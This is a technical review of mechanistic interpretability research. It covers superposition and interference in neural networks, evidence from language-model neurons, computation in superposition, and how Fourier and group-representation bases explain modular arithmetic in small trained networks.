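Shi and colleagues define superposition by two conditions. First, every feature's direction must overlap with at least one other feature's, meaning that their dot product isn't zero. This excludes a code that is merely rotated. Second, a single decoder, a function that estimates the features from the layer's activity, must recover all of them to a chosen accuracy, which rules out directions so crowded that no decoder could recover the features' values.

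Superposition makes polysemantic neurons (those that respond to several unrelated features) unavoidable, because if *n* neurons respond to many more than *n* features, the average neuron must respond to more than one. But polysemantic neurons don't prove superposition. Rotation also produces them, and chance can too. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 study of networks that had enough neurons for every feature, but random starting weights put several features on the same neuron, and training left them there. To demonstrate superposition, a researcher has to find more features than dimensions, which is impossible from studying one neuron.

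Superposition can occur even when each feature is on a single neuron. Gurnee and colleagues imagine a layer with 100 neurons that each represent one feature of Python code and one feature of romance novels. The layer then represents 200 features, and later layers can separate them using other information about the kind of text. A researcher who probed this layer only on code would find 100 apparently perfect Python neurons.

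A network can also leave features out. *Emergent phases of superposition* (2026) analyses a small model that compresses its inputs into fewer dimensions and then reconstructs them. If the model represents no more features than it has dimensions, the features' directions can be at right angles. If it represents more, the directions must overlap. Even then, the model may drop some features by giving them directions of almost zero length, and a negative probe result for those features is correct.

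### Interference

Suppose a layer has *n* dimensions and represents *m* features. Feature *i* has strength $f_i$ and a direction $w_i$ of length one. If the directions are the columns of a matrix $W$, the layer's activity is

$$h = Wf = f_1w_1 + f_2w_2 + \dots + f_mw_m.$$

Reading the activity along the direction of feature *i* gives

$$w_i \cdot h = f_i + \sum_{j\neq i}(w_i\cdot w_j)\,f_j.$$

The sum on the right is interference, the contribution of other features to the reading. It vanishes when all the directions are at right angles. When *m* exceeds *n*, the overlaps cannot all be zero, and their squares have a minimum total:

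$$\sum_{i\neq j}(w_i\cdot w_j)^2 \ \ge\ \frac{m(m-n)}{n}$$

The bound follows from the matrix $W^\top W$, which contains all the dot products. Its diagonal entries are 1, so its eigenvalues add up to *m*, but at most *n* of them can be nonzero. The sum of the squared eigenvalues equals the sum of all the squared entries, and it is at least $m^2/n$, which it reaches when the *n* eigenvalues are equal. Subtracting *m* for the diagonal gives the bound.

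The unavoidable overlap can be small. With 10,000 features in 1,000 dimensions, the bound allows a typical overlap of about 0.03. If ten other features are active at strength 1 and their overlaps have random signs, the interference is about 0.1. With a thousand active features, it would be about 0.95, almost as large as the signal. Superposition therefore works best when features are sparse, meaning few are active on any one input.

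Gurnee and colleagues distinguish two kinds of interference. In alternating interference, one feature is present and an overlapping one is absent, so the network has to distinguish a strong reading from a weak one, which it can do with a cut-off. In simultaneous interference, both features are present, and the network has to distinguish the pair from one unusually strong feature, which is harder. If each feature occurs independently with a small probability *p*, alternating interference has a probability of roughly $2p$ and simultaneous interference $p^2$, so making features rarer reduces simultaneous interference much faster.

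### Two features in one dimension

Shi and colleagues work through the smallest case of superposition, in which two features share a single dimension. The features $f_1$ and $f_2$ are independent, and each is 1 with probability *p* and otherwise 0. They have opposite directions, so the value along the dimension is $h = f_1 - f_2$. A ReLU decoder estimates the first feature as ReLU(*h*) and the second as ReLU(−*h*).

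| *f*₁, *f*₂ | Probability | *h* | ReLU(*h*) | ReLU(−*h*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (1 − *p*)² | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | *p*(1 − *p*) | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | *p*(1 − *p*) | −1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | *p*² | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The estimates are wrong only when both features are present, because they then cancel. The mean squared error for each feature is $p^2$. Each feature has variance $p(1-p)$, so the share of variance that the decoder explains is

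$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{p^2}{p(1-p)} = 1 - \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

This is 89 percent when *p* is 0.1 and 99 percent when *p* is 0.01.

A linear decoder can only multiply *h* by a constant and add another constant. The best it can do is explain the squared correlation between $f_1$ and *h*. Writing *v* for the variance of each feature, the covariance of $f_1$ and *h* is *v* and the variance of *h* is 2*v*, so

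$$R^2_{\text{linear}} = \frac{v^2}{v\cdot 2v} = \frac12.$$

No linear decoder leaves less than half of either feature's variance unexplained, however rare the features are. (When *p* is above one third, the features coincide so often that the linear decoder is the better of the two.)

### Consequences for linear probes

In this example, a researcher could wrongly conclude from a linear probe's score of 0.5 that the layer represents the feature only weakly. Any rule that ranks neurons or directions by correlation has the same problem.

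Yes-or-no probes are less vulnerable because their cut-off is a nonlinear step. Predicting that $f_1$ is present whenever *h* exceeds 0.5 is wrong only with probability $p^2$. But a cut-off can't separate a weak instance of the target feature from strong interference in the same direction. The problem is worse for single ReLU neurons. Their activity can't be negative, so two features that share one can't take opposite sides of zero the way the features in the example do.

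More dimensions make features easier to recover, but a linear decoder needs more of them than other methods do. Shi and colleagues report a 2026 proof that recovering every combination of *k* active features with one fixed linear map requires a number of dimensions that grows almost as fast as *k*². A decoder that searches for the sparsest set of features consistent with the activity needs a number roughly proportional to *k*, provided that the feature directions are suitable. The quadratic result applies to the worst possible combinations, so a probe that only has to be right on average may need fewer dimensions. If a linear probe fails, a small nonlinear one is worth trying, but it needs a control for memorization.

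### The "social security" neurons

In the best-known example from a real language model, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) used sparse probing to look for neurons in the Pythia models that detect 21 compounds. One was "social security", whose two words are separate tokens but together have a meaning of their own. For each compound, they found many neurons that separated it almost perfectly from phrases containing only one of its words. But on a wider range of text, the same neurons also responded to a huge variety of unrelated phrases.

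For "social security", the researchers picked three neurons from the same layer of Pythia 1B. Each one responds to the phrase and mostly doesn't respond to either word without the other, but some unrelated phrases activate it even more strongly, so no cut-off on a single neuron can isolate the phrase. The sum of the three neurons' activations almost perfectly separated "social security" from every other combination of tokens they observed.

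Summing the activities works because, apart from "social security", the neurons respond to different phrases. Suppose each of the three neurons has an activity of 3 on "social security" and up to 5 on other phrases, but no other phrase activates more than one of them. The sum is then 9 for "social security" and at most 5 for any other phrase.

Phrases of this kind are well suited to superposition. Only one two-word phrase can end at a given token, so two of them never interfere at the same time. Each phrase is also either present or absent, and neither word alone is enough, which makes it easy to leave a wide gap between the two cases. Evidence that a passage is in French, by contrast, accumulates gradually over many words. Gurnee and colleagues suggest that this difference is why they found apparently dedicated neurons for languages but not for compound words.

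To check whether the layer had merely been rotated, the researchers compared the 50 best single neurons with the 50 best coordinates from random mixtures of the same neurons. The neurons predicted the compounds better, so the neuron basis seems to matter. The researchers also found large input weights combined with strongly negative biases in roughly the first quarter of the MLP layers. A neuron with such weights and biases stays off unless several inputs coincide, as one would expect if early layers use shared neurons to detect many phrases.

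The evidence for superposition is strong but indirect. Gurnee and colleagues argued that a model must have more features than neurons because it responds correctly to so many names, phrases and facts, but they didn't count that many features. The sum of the three neurons shows that the phrase is encoded, but it doesn't show whether later layers use it.

### Superposition, union or conjunction

Suppose the best single neuron predicts a property poorly, but a probe on *k* neurons predicts it well. Superposition would produce this result, but so would two other arrangements.

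The property may be a union of narrower features. If a model has one neuron for footballers, another for baseball players and so on, none of them detects athletes in general, but a probe can combine them. The property may also be a conjunction, such as Gurnee and colleagues' example of living female footballers. A model might have separate neurons for being alive, being female and playing football. A probe on all three would do well even if the model never combines them, because the probe adds the three signals and applies a cut-off.

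The researcher can test for a union by checking which of the *k* neurons are active together on positive examples. In a union, usually only one is active at a time. If they are regularly active together, this rules out a union of separate types but not a conjunction, because all three neurons are also active for a living female footballer.

| Arrangement | Active on a typical positive example | What else activates each neuron |
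|---|---|---|
| Union | One of the *k* neurons | Little else |
| Conjunction | All *k* neurons | Inputs with one part of the property, such as other living people |
| Superposition | Most or all of the *k* neurons | Unrelated inputs |

Looking at what else activates each neuron is the best way to distinguish the last two. The "female" neuron should respond to women generally, while a "social security" neuron responds to unrelated phrases. This test requires a broad sample of text and a judgement about which phrases are unrelated. A rotated feature can also activate several neurons together, so it is still necessary to compare against random rotations.

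### Storing features and computing new ones

The residual stream mostly has to store many features that earlier layers have already computed, so that later layers can read them. An MLP layer has the harder job of computing new features. If it evaluates more nonlinear functions than it has neurons, it performs computation in superposition. Interference then passes through the nonlinearity along with the signal, and the output has to contain little enough interference for the next layer to use it.

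Adler and Shavit (2024), in *On the Complexity of Neural Computation in Superposition*, calculated how many neurons this takes. Their main task is to compute *m* ANDs, each of which is true when two particular inputs are both active. At most two inputs are active at once, and both inputs and outputs are in superposition. Ignoring constant factors, their results compare with mere storage as follows:

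| Task | Neurons needed | For a million features |
|---|---|---|
| Store which features are active | log *m* | 20 |
| Compute the features: lower bound | √(*m* log *m*) | 4,500 |
| Compute the features: known construction | √*m* log *m* | 20,000 |

(The last column uses logarithms to base 2, and shows only the scale.)

The lower bound comes from a counting argument. A network architecture that can compute any ordered list of *m* ANDs needs different parameters for each list. The same *m* ANDs can appear in $m!$ orders, which take about $m\log_2 m$ bits to distinguish. A network with a fixed number of *n*-by-*n* weight matrices and a fixed number of bits per weight holds on the order of $n^2$ bits, so $n^2$ must be at least proportional to $m \log m$. This means *n* neurons can compute at most on the order of $n^2/\log n$ features, although they can store exponentially many.

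This limit applies to an architecture that must be able to compute every list in the family, but a particular function can need fewer neurons. Shi and colleagues describe a 2024 construction by Hänni and colleagues that makes every pairwise AND of *d* inputs readable from a single layer. If the inputs are not in superposition, the layer's width grows only as $\log^8 d$. This growth is asymptotically slow, but $\log_2^8 d$ is already about 25 billion for a million inputs.

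### An AND spread over ten neurons

The simplest construction in Adler and Shavit shows how neurons can share this work. Assign each output a random set of neurons, say ten. To compute *a* AND *b*, connect both inputs to all ten with weight 1 and give each neuron a bias of −1:

$$h_i = \text{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$$

The ten neurons are active only when *a* and *b* are both 1. Averaging their activities and checking whether the result exceeds one half gives the answer.

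A second output, *c* AND *d*, can use ten neurons that include one from the first set. The shared neuron computes ReLU(*a* + *b* + *c* + *d* − 1), so it outputs 1 when only *a* and *c* are 1, although neither AND is true. This adds only 0.1 to each average, which the cut-off removes. With many more outputs, every neuron belongs to many sets, and the construction still works as long as the sets overlap little.

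Single-neuron tests would make this layer look much less capable than it is. The shared neuron is active for any of the six pairs of the four inputs, so it is a poor detector of *a* AND *b*. Ablating it when *a* and *b* are both active lowers the average from 1 to 0.9, which doesn't change the answer.

Adler and Shavit report that later work found the same technique in small networks trained by ordinary gradient descent. But a successful probe for an AND doesn't show that training produced the AND, because, according to Shi and colleagues, Hänni and colleagues also proved that suitable random layers make every pairwise AND approximately readable from their activity. Running the same probe on an untrained network is therefore an essential control.

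### The compressed computation dispute

It is harder to establish whether training finds such solutions by itself, and researchers have already misinterpreted one toy model. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun et al., 2025) introduced this network, which receives 100 sparse inputs between −1 and 1 and has to output $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$ for each. It has only 50 ReLU neurons, plus a residual connection that carries the inputs past them. Computing 50 of the ReLUs perfectly and ignoring the rest would give an average loss of 0.083 per feature. The trained network had a lower loss, so it seemed to compute more than 50 functions with 50 neurons. Braun and colleagues called this "compressed computation" and suspected that it might differ subtly from computation in superposition.

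Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the residual connection. The model places its 100 inputs along random directions that are nearly, but not exactly, at right angles. The residual connection therefore leaks a little of each input into the outputs for the others, and the neurons can lower the loss by correcting the leak. Their effective target is

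$$y = \text{ReLU}(x) + Mx,$$

where the matrix $M$ contains the corrections. When the researchers set $M$ to zero, the network no longer beat the simple solution. A network trained with the leak lost its advantage as soon as they fine-tuned it without one. Increasing $M$ improved the loss up to a point, and the neurons' weights lay mostly along the 50 strongest directions of $M$. This is good evidence that the better loss came from a linear correction rather than from extra ReLUs, although the researchers could not fully reconstruct the trained solution.

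In *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then removed the residual connection and changed the loss. The network again computed half the ReLUs and ignored the others when trained on the usual squared error, but it computed all 100 about equally well when trained on the fourth power of the error. The fourth power penalizes large errors more heavily, including those from ignoring a feature. For example, errors of 1 and 0 add up to almost the same as two errors of 0.7 when squared (1 against 0.98), but to about twice as much when raised to the fourth power (1 against 0.48).

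The solution resembles the shared sets of neurons in the AND construction. Each input activates five to seven of the 50 neurons, and each neuron responds to 10 to 12 inputs. If one input is active at a time, each of those inputs accounts for about one in eleven of the neuron's activations. To check that the set of neurons identifies the input, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim moved one input's activity onto another input's neurons. The strongest output switched to the second input in every pair they tested. They also rebuilt the network from the list of neuron sets and three numbers. The rebuilt network's loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network, whereas ignoring half the inputs gave a loss 28 times as high.

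These findings are compatible, because the networks had different targets and losses. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (2026) likewise summarizes the exchange as showing that the original model mostly exploited the mixing term, while the fourth-power version does compute in superposition. The three compressed-computation papers share a senior author, so they are not independent, but Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim report that concurrent work by Gibson found similar codes in a network that identifies which inputs are active. The result may still not be relevant to language models, because they are trained on a different task with a different loss, and training on squared error produced no such solution to this task.

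### Evidence from trained language models

Researchers can compare the number of features with the number of neurons in toy networks, where they know the features in advance, but nobody has a complete list of a language model's features. The clearest case of overlap is at the output, where a model has a direction for every token in its vocabulary. GPT-2 small has about 50,000 tokens and only 768 dimensions, so these directions must overlap. In a 2025 study, Shi and colleagues treated tokens as features and predicted from a toy model that loss should fall in proportion to 1/width. In open language models, the fitted exponent was 0.91 instead of 1. This supports superposition at the output, but the study didn't measure the intermediate layers.

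The "social security" neurons are still among the most direct evidence about individual neurons in the intermediate layers, although they were found in 2023 and in small models. Much of the other evidence comes from sparse autoencoders, which recover many interpretable directions but don't show that the model computes with them.

Theory predicts that a network computing in superposition must keep suppressing the small errors that interference creates, while preserving real features. A small push along one feature's direction should therefore affect the network more than an equal push that mixes two. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) tested this on six models with 1.7 to 9 billion parameters in *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*. They pushed the residual stream at an early layer and measured how large the push had to be before activity near the end of the model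 changed substantially.

Let *a* and *b* be a push's components along two directions, each divided by the amount needed to produce that change alone. The researchers fitted the results to

$$|a|^q + |b|^q = 1.$$

If only the overall size of the push mattered, *q* would be 2. It was about 2.3 for directions that separate concepts such as gender or verb tense, above 2 for directions from a sparse autoencoder, and close to 2 for random directions. The difference is small. At a *q* of 2.3, an even mixture has to be about 5 percent larger than a push along one direction for the same effect. Still, the result shows that the models respond differently to some directions than to random ones, which is consistent with computation in superposition. But these are directions in the residual stream, so the experiment doesn't identify the neurons responsible or count the functions they compute.

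So far, researchers have identified complete codes for computation in superposition only in toy networks. A complete code specifies each feature's set of neurons and the rule for decoding it. The definition also assumes that each feature has one direction, but Lee and colleagues list exceptions in language models, including days of the week arranged in a circle. According to Shi and colleagues, nobody has measured how much of the polysemanticity in a trained model comes from superposition and how much comes from rotation or chance effects of training.

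## Deriving a basis from the structure of the task

Researchers can more easily tell which features to look for in small mathematical tasks, such as addition or multiplication, because they can use the structure of the operation to work out which functions the network's neurons are likely to compute. The best-studied case is modular addition, which means adding two whole numbers and keeping the remainder after dividing the sum by a fixed number.

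### Addition on a circle

Hours on a clock face add modulo 12. Three hours after 10 o'clock is 1 o'clock, because 13 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 12. Each hour is a turn of 30 degrees, so adding hours means adding angles.

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, found that a small transformer had learned to add in much the same way. They trained the model, which had one layer with 512 ReLU neurons, to add modulo 113 on 30 percent of all pairs of numbers. It memorized the training pairs early, but it took around 10,000 passes through them before it could add the remaining pairs. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking.

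The trained model places each number on several circles. On the circle with frequency *k*, the numbers from 0 to 112 go round *k* times, so *a* is at the angle $w_k a$, where $w_k = 2\pi k/113$. The model then adds in three steps.

1. It represents *a* by $\cos(w_k a)$ and $\sin(w_k a)$, and *b* in the same way.
2. Its attention and MLP layers combine these values into the cosine and sine of the summed angle. If $A = w_k a$ and $B = w_k b$ are the two angles, school trigonometry gives:

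$$\cos(A+B) = \cos A\cos B - \sin A\sin B$$

$$\sin(A+B) = \sin A\cos B + \cos A\sin B$$

3. Its output weights compare the summed angle with the angle of every candidate answer *c*, and add up the results over frequencies:

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a+b-c)\big)$$

For the correct answer, every cosine equals 1. For a wrong answer, the cosines differ between frequencies and partly cancel.

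This model used only five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). For 433 of the 512 neurons, a simple function of the sines and cosines at one frequency explained over 85 percent of the variance in activity. The inputs that activate such a neuron would still look unrelated. For example, a wave with frequency 42 that peaks at 0 is next highest at 35 and 78, and then at 43 and 70. Since 42 × 35 = 1,470, which leaves a remainder of 1 modulo 113, 35 is right next to 0 on the circle for that frequency. A researcher who listed such a neuron's strongest inputs would probably call it polysemantic.

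### Multiplication in logarithm order

Two studies from 2024 reported that multiplication needed waves at all frequencies, unlike addition, which needed only a sparse set. Nguyen argued that this result came from using the wrong function basis. He trained a network of the same design as Nanda and colleagues' to multiply the numbers from 1 to 112 modulo 113. None of its 512 neurons was tuned to a single frequency with the inputs in their usual order, but 496 were after he reordered the inputs by discrete logarithm.

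The reordering is easier to follow modulo 7. The powers of 3, starting from 3⁰, leave the remainders 1, 3, 2, 6, 4 and 5, and then repeat. Every number from 1 to 6 appears once, so 3 is a generator, and the discrete logarithm of a number is the power of 3 that produces it. Suppose a neuron responds as follows, with + for high activity and − for low:

| Input | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
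| Discrete logarithm | 0 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 |
| Response | + | + | − | + | − | − |

With the inputs in their usual order, the response + + − + − − has no obvious pattern. Its strongest frequency holds only 67 percent of its energy, so this neuron would fail Nguyen's 85 percent test. Sorting the inputs by logarithm puts them in the order 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, and the response becomes + − + − + −, a regular wave with all its energy at one frequency.

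Logarithms are the right choice because they turn multiplication into addition. For example, 5 and 6 have logarithms 5 and 3 modulo 7. These add up to 8, which is 2 modulo 6, so the product is 3² = 9, which is 2 modulo 7. Multiplying directly gives 30, which is also 2 modulo 7. For the same reason, multiplying nonzero numbers modulo 113 is equivalent to adding their logarithms modulo 112. *The Geometric Inductive Bias of Grokking* (2026) also notes that this task has the same kind of Fourier decomposition as addition.

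Nguyen found the same change in the embedding matrix, which holds the network's initial vector for each number. He used the Gini coefficient to measure how unevenly the matrix's strength was spread over frequencies. The coefficient is 0 when all frequencies are equally strong and approaches 1 when a single frequency dominates. It rose from 0.071 with the numbers in their usual order to 0.579 in logarithm order, where frequencies 2, 8, 47 and 56 stood out. It would have been 0.93 if those four had been equally strong and the rest absent, so other frequencies were still weakly present.

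The two analyses of the same network differ only in their function basis, which changed from waves in *a* to waves in the logarithm of *a*. The second analysis used 3 as the generator, but any of the 48 generators modulo 113 would give the same result. Switching generators multiplies every logarithm by a fixed number, which relabels the frequencies but doesn't change how much of a neuron's energy falls on its strongest one. Nguyen therefore could not have improved his result by trying several generators and keeping the best.

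### The need for several frequencies

Let *d* be the error in a candidate answer *c*, measured in logarithms: $d = \log a + \log b - \log c$. If the four frequencies have equal amplitudes, the candidate's logit is proportional to

$$\cos\frac{2\pi\cdot 2d}{112} + \cos\frac{2\pi\cdot 8d}{112} + \cos\frac{2\pi\cdot 47d}{112} + \cos\frac{2\pi\cdot 56d}{112}.$$

The correct answer has *d* = 0 and scores 4. None of the four frequencies would work well alone. Frequency 56, the counterpart of the + − + − + − neuron above, only distinguishes even from odd values of *d*, so 56 candidates tie for first place. Frequency 8 produces an eight-way tie, and frequency 2 a two-way tie. Frequency 47 shares no factor with 112, so the correct answer alone gets the highest score, but it exceeds the next-highest score by only $1 - \cos(2\pi/112)$, or about 0.0016.

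| Frequencies used | Lead over the nearest rival |
|---|---|
| 47 | 0.0016 |
| 2, 8, 56 | 0 |
| 2, 47, 56 | 0.22 |
| 2, 8, 47 | 0.23 |
| 8, 47, 56 | 0.29 |
| 2, 8, 47, 56 | 0.87 |

A network could make up for a small lead with larger weights. For a lead of 10 in the logits, frequency 47 alone would need an amplitude of about 6,400, while the four frequencies together would need only about 12 each. Nguyen trained with weight decay, which penalizes large weights, so training strongly favored using several frequencies.

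### Combining biased neurons

The sum over frequencies describes what the whole network computes, but no single neuron produces one of these clean cosines. In *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) explain how a network can build them from neurons that are each badly biased. They trained a network with 512 ReLU neurons in one hidden layer to add modulo 23, and found that each neuron's input weights followed a single wave, $\cos(\omega x + \varphi)$. Its output weights had the same frequency and twice the phase, $\cos(\omega j + 2\varphi)$, where *j* is the candidate answer.

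To keep the algebra simple, they replaced ReLU with squaring. The neuron then adds its input waves for *x* and *y*, squares the sum and multiplies it by its output wave. Its contribution to candidate *j* is proportional to

$$\cos^2\!\Big(\frac{\omega(x-y)}{2}\Big)\Big[\cos(\omega(x+y-j)) + 2\cos(\omega j + 2\varphi) + \cos(\omega(x+y+j)+4\varphi)\Big].$$

Only the first term in the brackets favours the correct answer. The second is twice as large and favours the same candidates whatever the inputs are. But unlike the first term, the last two depend on the neuron's phase $\varphi$. If the neurons at each frequency have evenly spread phases, these two terms cancel when the network adds up the neurons' contributions. He et al. compare this to a majority vote.

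The factor in front of the brackets doesn't depend on the phase, so it survives. Expanding it gives

$$\tfrac12\cos(\omega(x+y-j)) + \tfrac14\cos(\omega(2x-j)) + \tfrac14\cos(\omega(2y-j)).$$

Summing each cosine over all frequencies produces a spike at one candidate. The network gives its highest score to *x* + *y*, but it also produces false peaks at 2*x* and 2*y*. For 3 + 5 modulo 23, the scores are 10.5 for the correct answer 8, 4.75 each for 6 and 10, and −1 for every other candidate, up to a common scale.

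Squaring is a reasonable stand-in for ReLU here. When He and colleagues replaced ReLU with squaring or the absolute value in the trained network, it still answered every pair correctly. When they used a linear or cubic function instead, accuracy fell to about 4 percent, roughly chance. ReLU(*x*) equals *x*/2 + |*x*|/2, and the linear terms cancel across phases as the unwanted terms do.

Single-neuron tests necessarily understate the computation here. A neuron's own output mostly reflects its bias, and ablating one of several hundred neurons removes only one of that many contributions to the result. The exact cancellation requires every frequency to be present and the phases to be perfectly balanced, but transformers usually use fewer frequencies. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) summarizes earlier work in which one-layer MLPs used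 about as many frequencies as possible and one-layer transformers used substantially fewer. With only four frequencies, wrong answers keep much of their score, and the closest one in the table above scores 3.13 out of 4.

### Testing whether the network uses the frequencies

Nguyen's evidence shows that the network encodes numbers as waves in their logarithms. He doesn't report removing any of the four frequencies, so the claim that the network uses them rests on how well they would solve the task. He found the same structure for ten prime moduli, but when the modulus was 113, only about 80 percent of random seeds produced it. The other runs may have used another algorithm or failed to generalize.

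The margin table suggests testing whether a network relies on the four waves by removing frequency 47 from its logits. If it does, the correct answer *c* should then tie with 113 − *c*, because adding 56 to a logarithm multiplies the number by −1. The network should begin to confuse 5 with 108, for example, which general damage would be unlikely to cause.

Nanda and colleagues ran such interventions for addition. Removing any of the five key frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing any other frequency did no harm. Keeping only the part of the MLP activity along ten directions, a cosine and a sine direction for each key frequency, halved the loss. Removing those ten directions instead raised it to 5.27, worse than giving every answer the same probability (4.73). The network therefore depended on ten directions in a space of 512 neurons, and the rest of the activity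 was slightly harmful noise.

A comparison with random frequencies makes the test more convincing. Sager, Vilimelis Aceituno and colleagues made this comparison in *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), using networks that add modulo 31. They ranked the 15 possible frequencies by their strength in the first layer's weights, then kept or removed the strongest. As a control, they did the same with randomly chosen frequencies. The results below are test accuracies for their standard training method, averaged over five networks.

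| Number of frequencies | Keep strongest | Keep random | Remove strongest | Remove random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.23 | 0.10 | 0.83 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.44 | 0.83 |
| 8 | 0.97 | 0.58 | 0.06 | 0.44 |

In every network, the strongest frequencies mattered more than a random set of the same size, for every size from 2 to 14. The researchers ranked the frequencies using the weights alone, so they could not have chosen them for their effect on accuracy. The random sets also include some strong frequencies by chance, which makes the test stricter. But these networks needed about eight of the 15 frequencies to work well, so their solution was much less sparse than the one Nanda and colleagues found.

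### Clock and pizza

Even when a network clearly uses particular frequencies, it may combine them in more than one way. Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Clock and the Pizza*, named the procedure that Nanda and colleagues had found the clock algorithm, and discovered an alternative that they called the pizza algorithm. Both place numbers on a circle. At a single frequency *w*, their logits are:

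$$\text{clock: } \cos(w(a+b-c)) \qquad\qquad \text{pizza: } \Big|\cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\Big|\cos(w(a+b-c))$$

The clock algorithm multiplies functions of *a* by functions of *b*, which attention can do. The pizza algorithm starts by averaging the two points on the circle:

$$\frac{E_a + E_b}{2} = \cos\frac{w(a-b)}{2}\,\Big(\cos\frac{w(a+b)}{2},\ \sin\frac{w(a+b)}{2}\Big)$$

If $E_a$ is the point for *a*, the average of $E_a$ and $E_b$ lies on a line through the centre whose angle is half that of the sum, so the network can find the answer by identifying that line. This needs only an absolute value, which two ReLU neurons can compute because |*x*| = ReLU(*x*) + ReLU(−*x*). The method fails when *a* and *b* are directly opposite each other on the circle, because their average is then at the centre and has no direction.

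A network that uses several circles can avoid this problem, since two numbers that are opposite on one circle are usually not opposite on another. Zhong and colleagues showed this in a transformer that added modulo 59, whose attention they had fixed so that it could not multiply its inputs. Its accuracy was 32.8 percent with only one of its circles left in place and 91.4 percent with three.

The two formulas are so similar that a good fit to one is weak evidence against the other. They differ only by the factor $|\cos(w(a-b)/2)|$. Over all pairs, the average of this factor is about $2/\pi$ and the average of its square is about ½. The best multiple of one formula therefore explains

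$$\frac{(2/\pi)^2}{1/2} = \frac{8}{\pi^2} \approx 0.81$$

of the variance of the other. This agrees with what Sager and colleagues measured when they generated artificial logits from each formula and fitted the other to them. In Zhong and colleagues' pizza network, the clock formula still explained about 75 percent of the variance once they had isolated a circle, while the pizza formula explained 99 percent. A researcher who had tried only the clock would have had a respectable fit to the wrong algorithm.

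Two other measurements separate the algorithms better. The first relies on the correct answer's logit, which depends on *a* − *b* in the pizza algorithm but not in the clock. Zhong and colleagues measured how much this logit varies among pairs with the same difference, and divided by how much it varies overall. This ratio, which they call distance irrelevance, was 0.17 in the pizza network and 0.85 in a standard transformer that used the clock. The second measurement compares how the logits respond to small changes in each input's vector. The pizza algorithm uses only the sum of the two vectors, so the responses should be the same. Their similarity was 99 percent in the pizza network and 33 percent in the clock network.

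A poor fit can mislead too. The clock's cosines explained only 57 percent of the logit variance in Sager and colleagues' standard networks, but the fitted function alone classified every held-out pair correctly. The networks also showed little sign of the pizza algorithm. Their distance irrelevance was at least 0.976, and adding the pizza formula to the fit explained at most another 0.12 percent of the variance, compared with 19 percent for artificial pizza logits. They may not have used the pizza algorithm, even though networks without attention might be expected to, because they had separate input weights for *a* and *b*, whereas the pizza network added the same kind of vector for each.

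Nguyen reports neither measurement for multiplication, so the evidence that his network works with logarithms is stronger than the evidence that it adds them with the clock algorithm.

### From frequencies to group representations

*A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) points out that the ordinary waves used for addition don't suit every operation. The more general theory concerns groups, which are sets with a rule for combining any two elements, where every element has an inverse that undoes it. Addition modulo 113 is one example, and the six rotations and reflections of an equilateral triangle are another. With the triangle, rotating and then reflecting gives a different result from reflecting and then rotating.

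A representation of a group assigns a matrix $\rho(g)$ to every element *g*, so that combining elements corresponds to multiplying matrices:

$$\rho(gh) = \rho(g)\rho(h)$$

A representation is irreducible if no change of coordinates splits all its matrices into the same smaller blocks. For modular addition, each frequency *k* gives one irreducible representation, which maps *a* to a rotation by $2\pi ka/p$, written as a single complex number. The symmetry group of an equilateral triangle has two irreducible representations made of single numbers and one made of 2-by-2 matrices.

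The Fourier transform of a function *f* on the group measures how strongly each representation contributes to it:

$$\hat f[\rho] = \sum_g \rho(g)^\dagger f(g)$$

The dagger means transposing the matrix and taking complex conjugates. For the triangle, the transform gives 1 + 1 + 4 = 6 coefficients for a function on six elements, so it loses no information. A researcher can apply it to a neuron's weights or responses, like an ordinary Fourier transform, and check whether one representation holds most of the energy.

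Theory gives some reason to expect that it will. *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) considers networks that learn to combine two elements of any finite group. It proves that, in an idealized model of training, each neuron almost surely ends up with a single irreducible representation, together with its complex conjugate. If that representation consists of matrices, the neuron's coefficients also become a rank-one matrix, in which every row is a multiple of the same row. The proof covers networks with one hidden layer whose neurons square their input, trained on the complete table of combinations.

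Which features a network has learned depends on the input encoding and the stage of training, as well as on the group. In *Sequential Group Composition*, Marchetti, Kunin and colleagues (2026) analysed networks trained from very small initial weights to combine a sequence of group elements. These networks learn one representation at a time, in an order that depends on how the elements are encoded as input vectors. If a network is examined partway through training, some representations may be missing because it hasn't learned them yet.

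### Predicting the basis from training data

In all these cases, the researcher has to recognize the group first. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Probability-Signature Dynamics*, instead derive the basis from statistics of the training data. For each value *x* of the first input, they form a matrix of probabilities:

$$\Phi_x(y, z) = P(\text{second input is } y \text{ and answer is } z \mid \text{first input is } x)$$

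When the initial weights are small, these matrices largely determine how the weights first change. The next step is to look for common eigenvectors, which are functions that each matrix only multiplies by a number. In a basis of these functions, the main equations of training separate, so each basis function grows or shrinks almost independently of the others.

For modular addition, each $\Phi_x$ shifts a list of values by *x* places. Shifting a wave only changes its phase, which in complex numbers means multiplying it by a constant. The shared eigenvectors are therefore the Fourier waves, and finding them this way doesn't require assuming that waves are relevant.

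Multiplication works the same way. In the example modulo 7, replacing each input with three times its value turns the response + + − + − − into − − + − + +, which is the original multiplied by −1. This pattern is therefore an eigenvector of multiplication by 3, and since every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3 modulo 7, it is an eigenvector of multiplication by all of them. A researcher could have found the right basis from the multiplication table without knowing about discrete logarithms.

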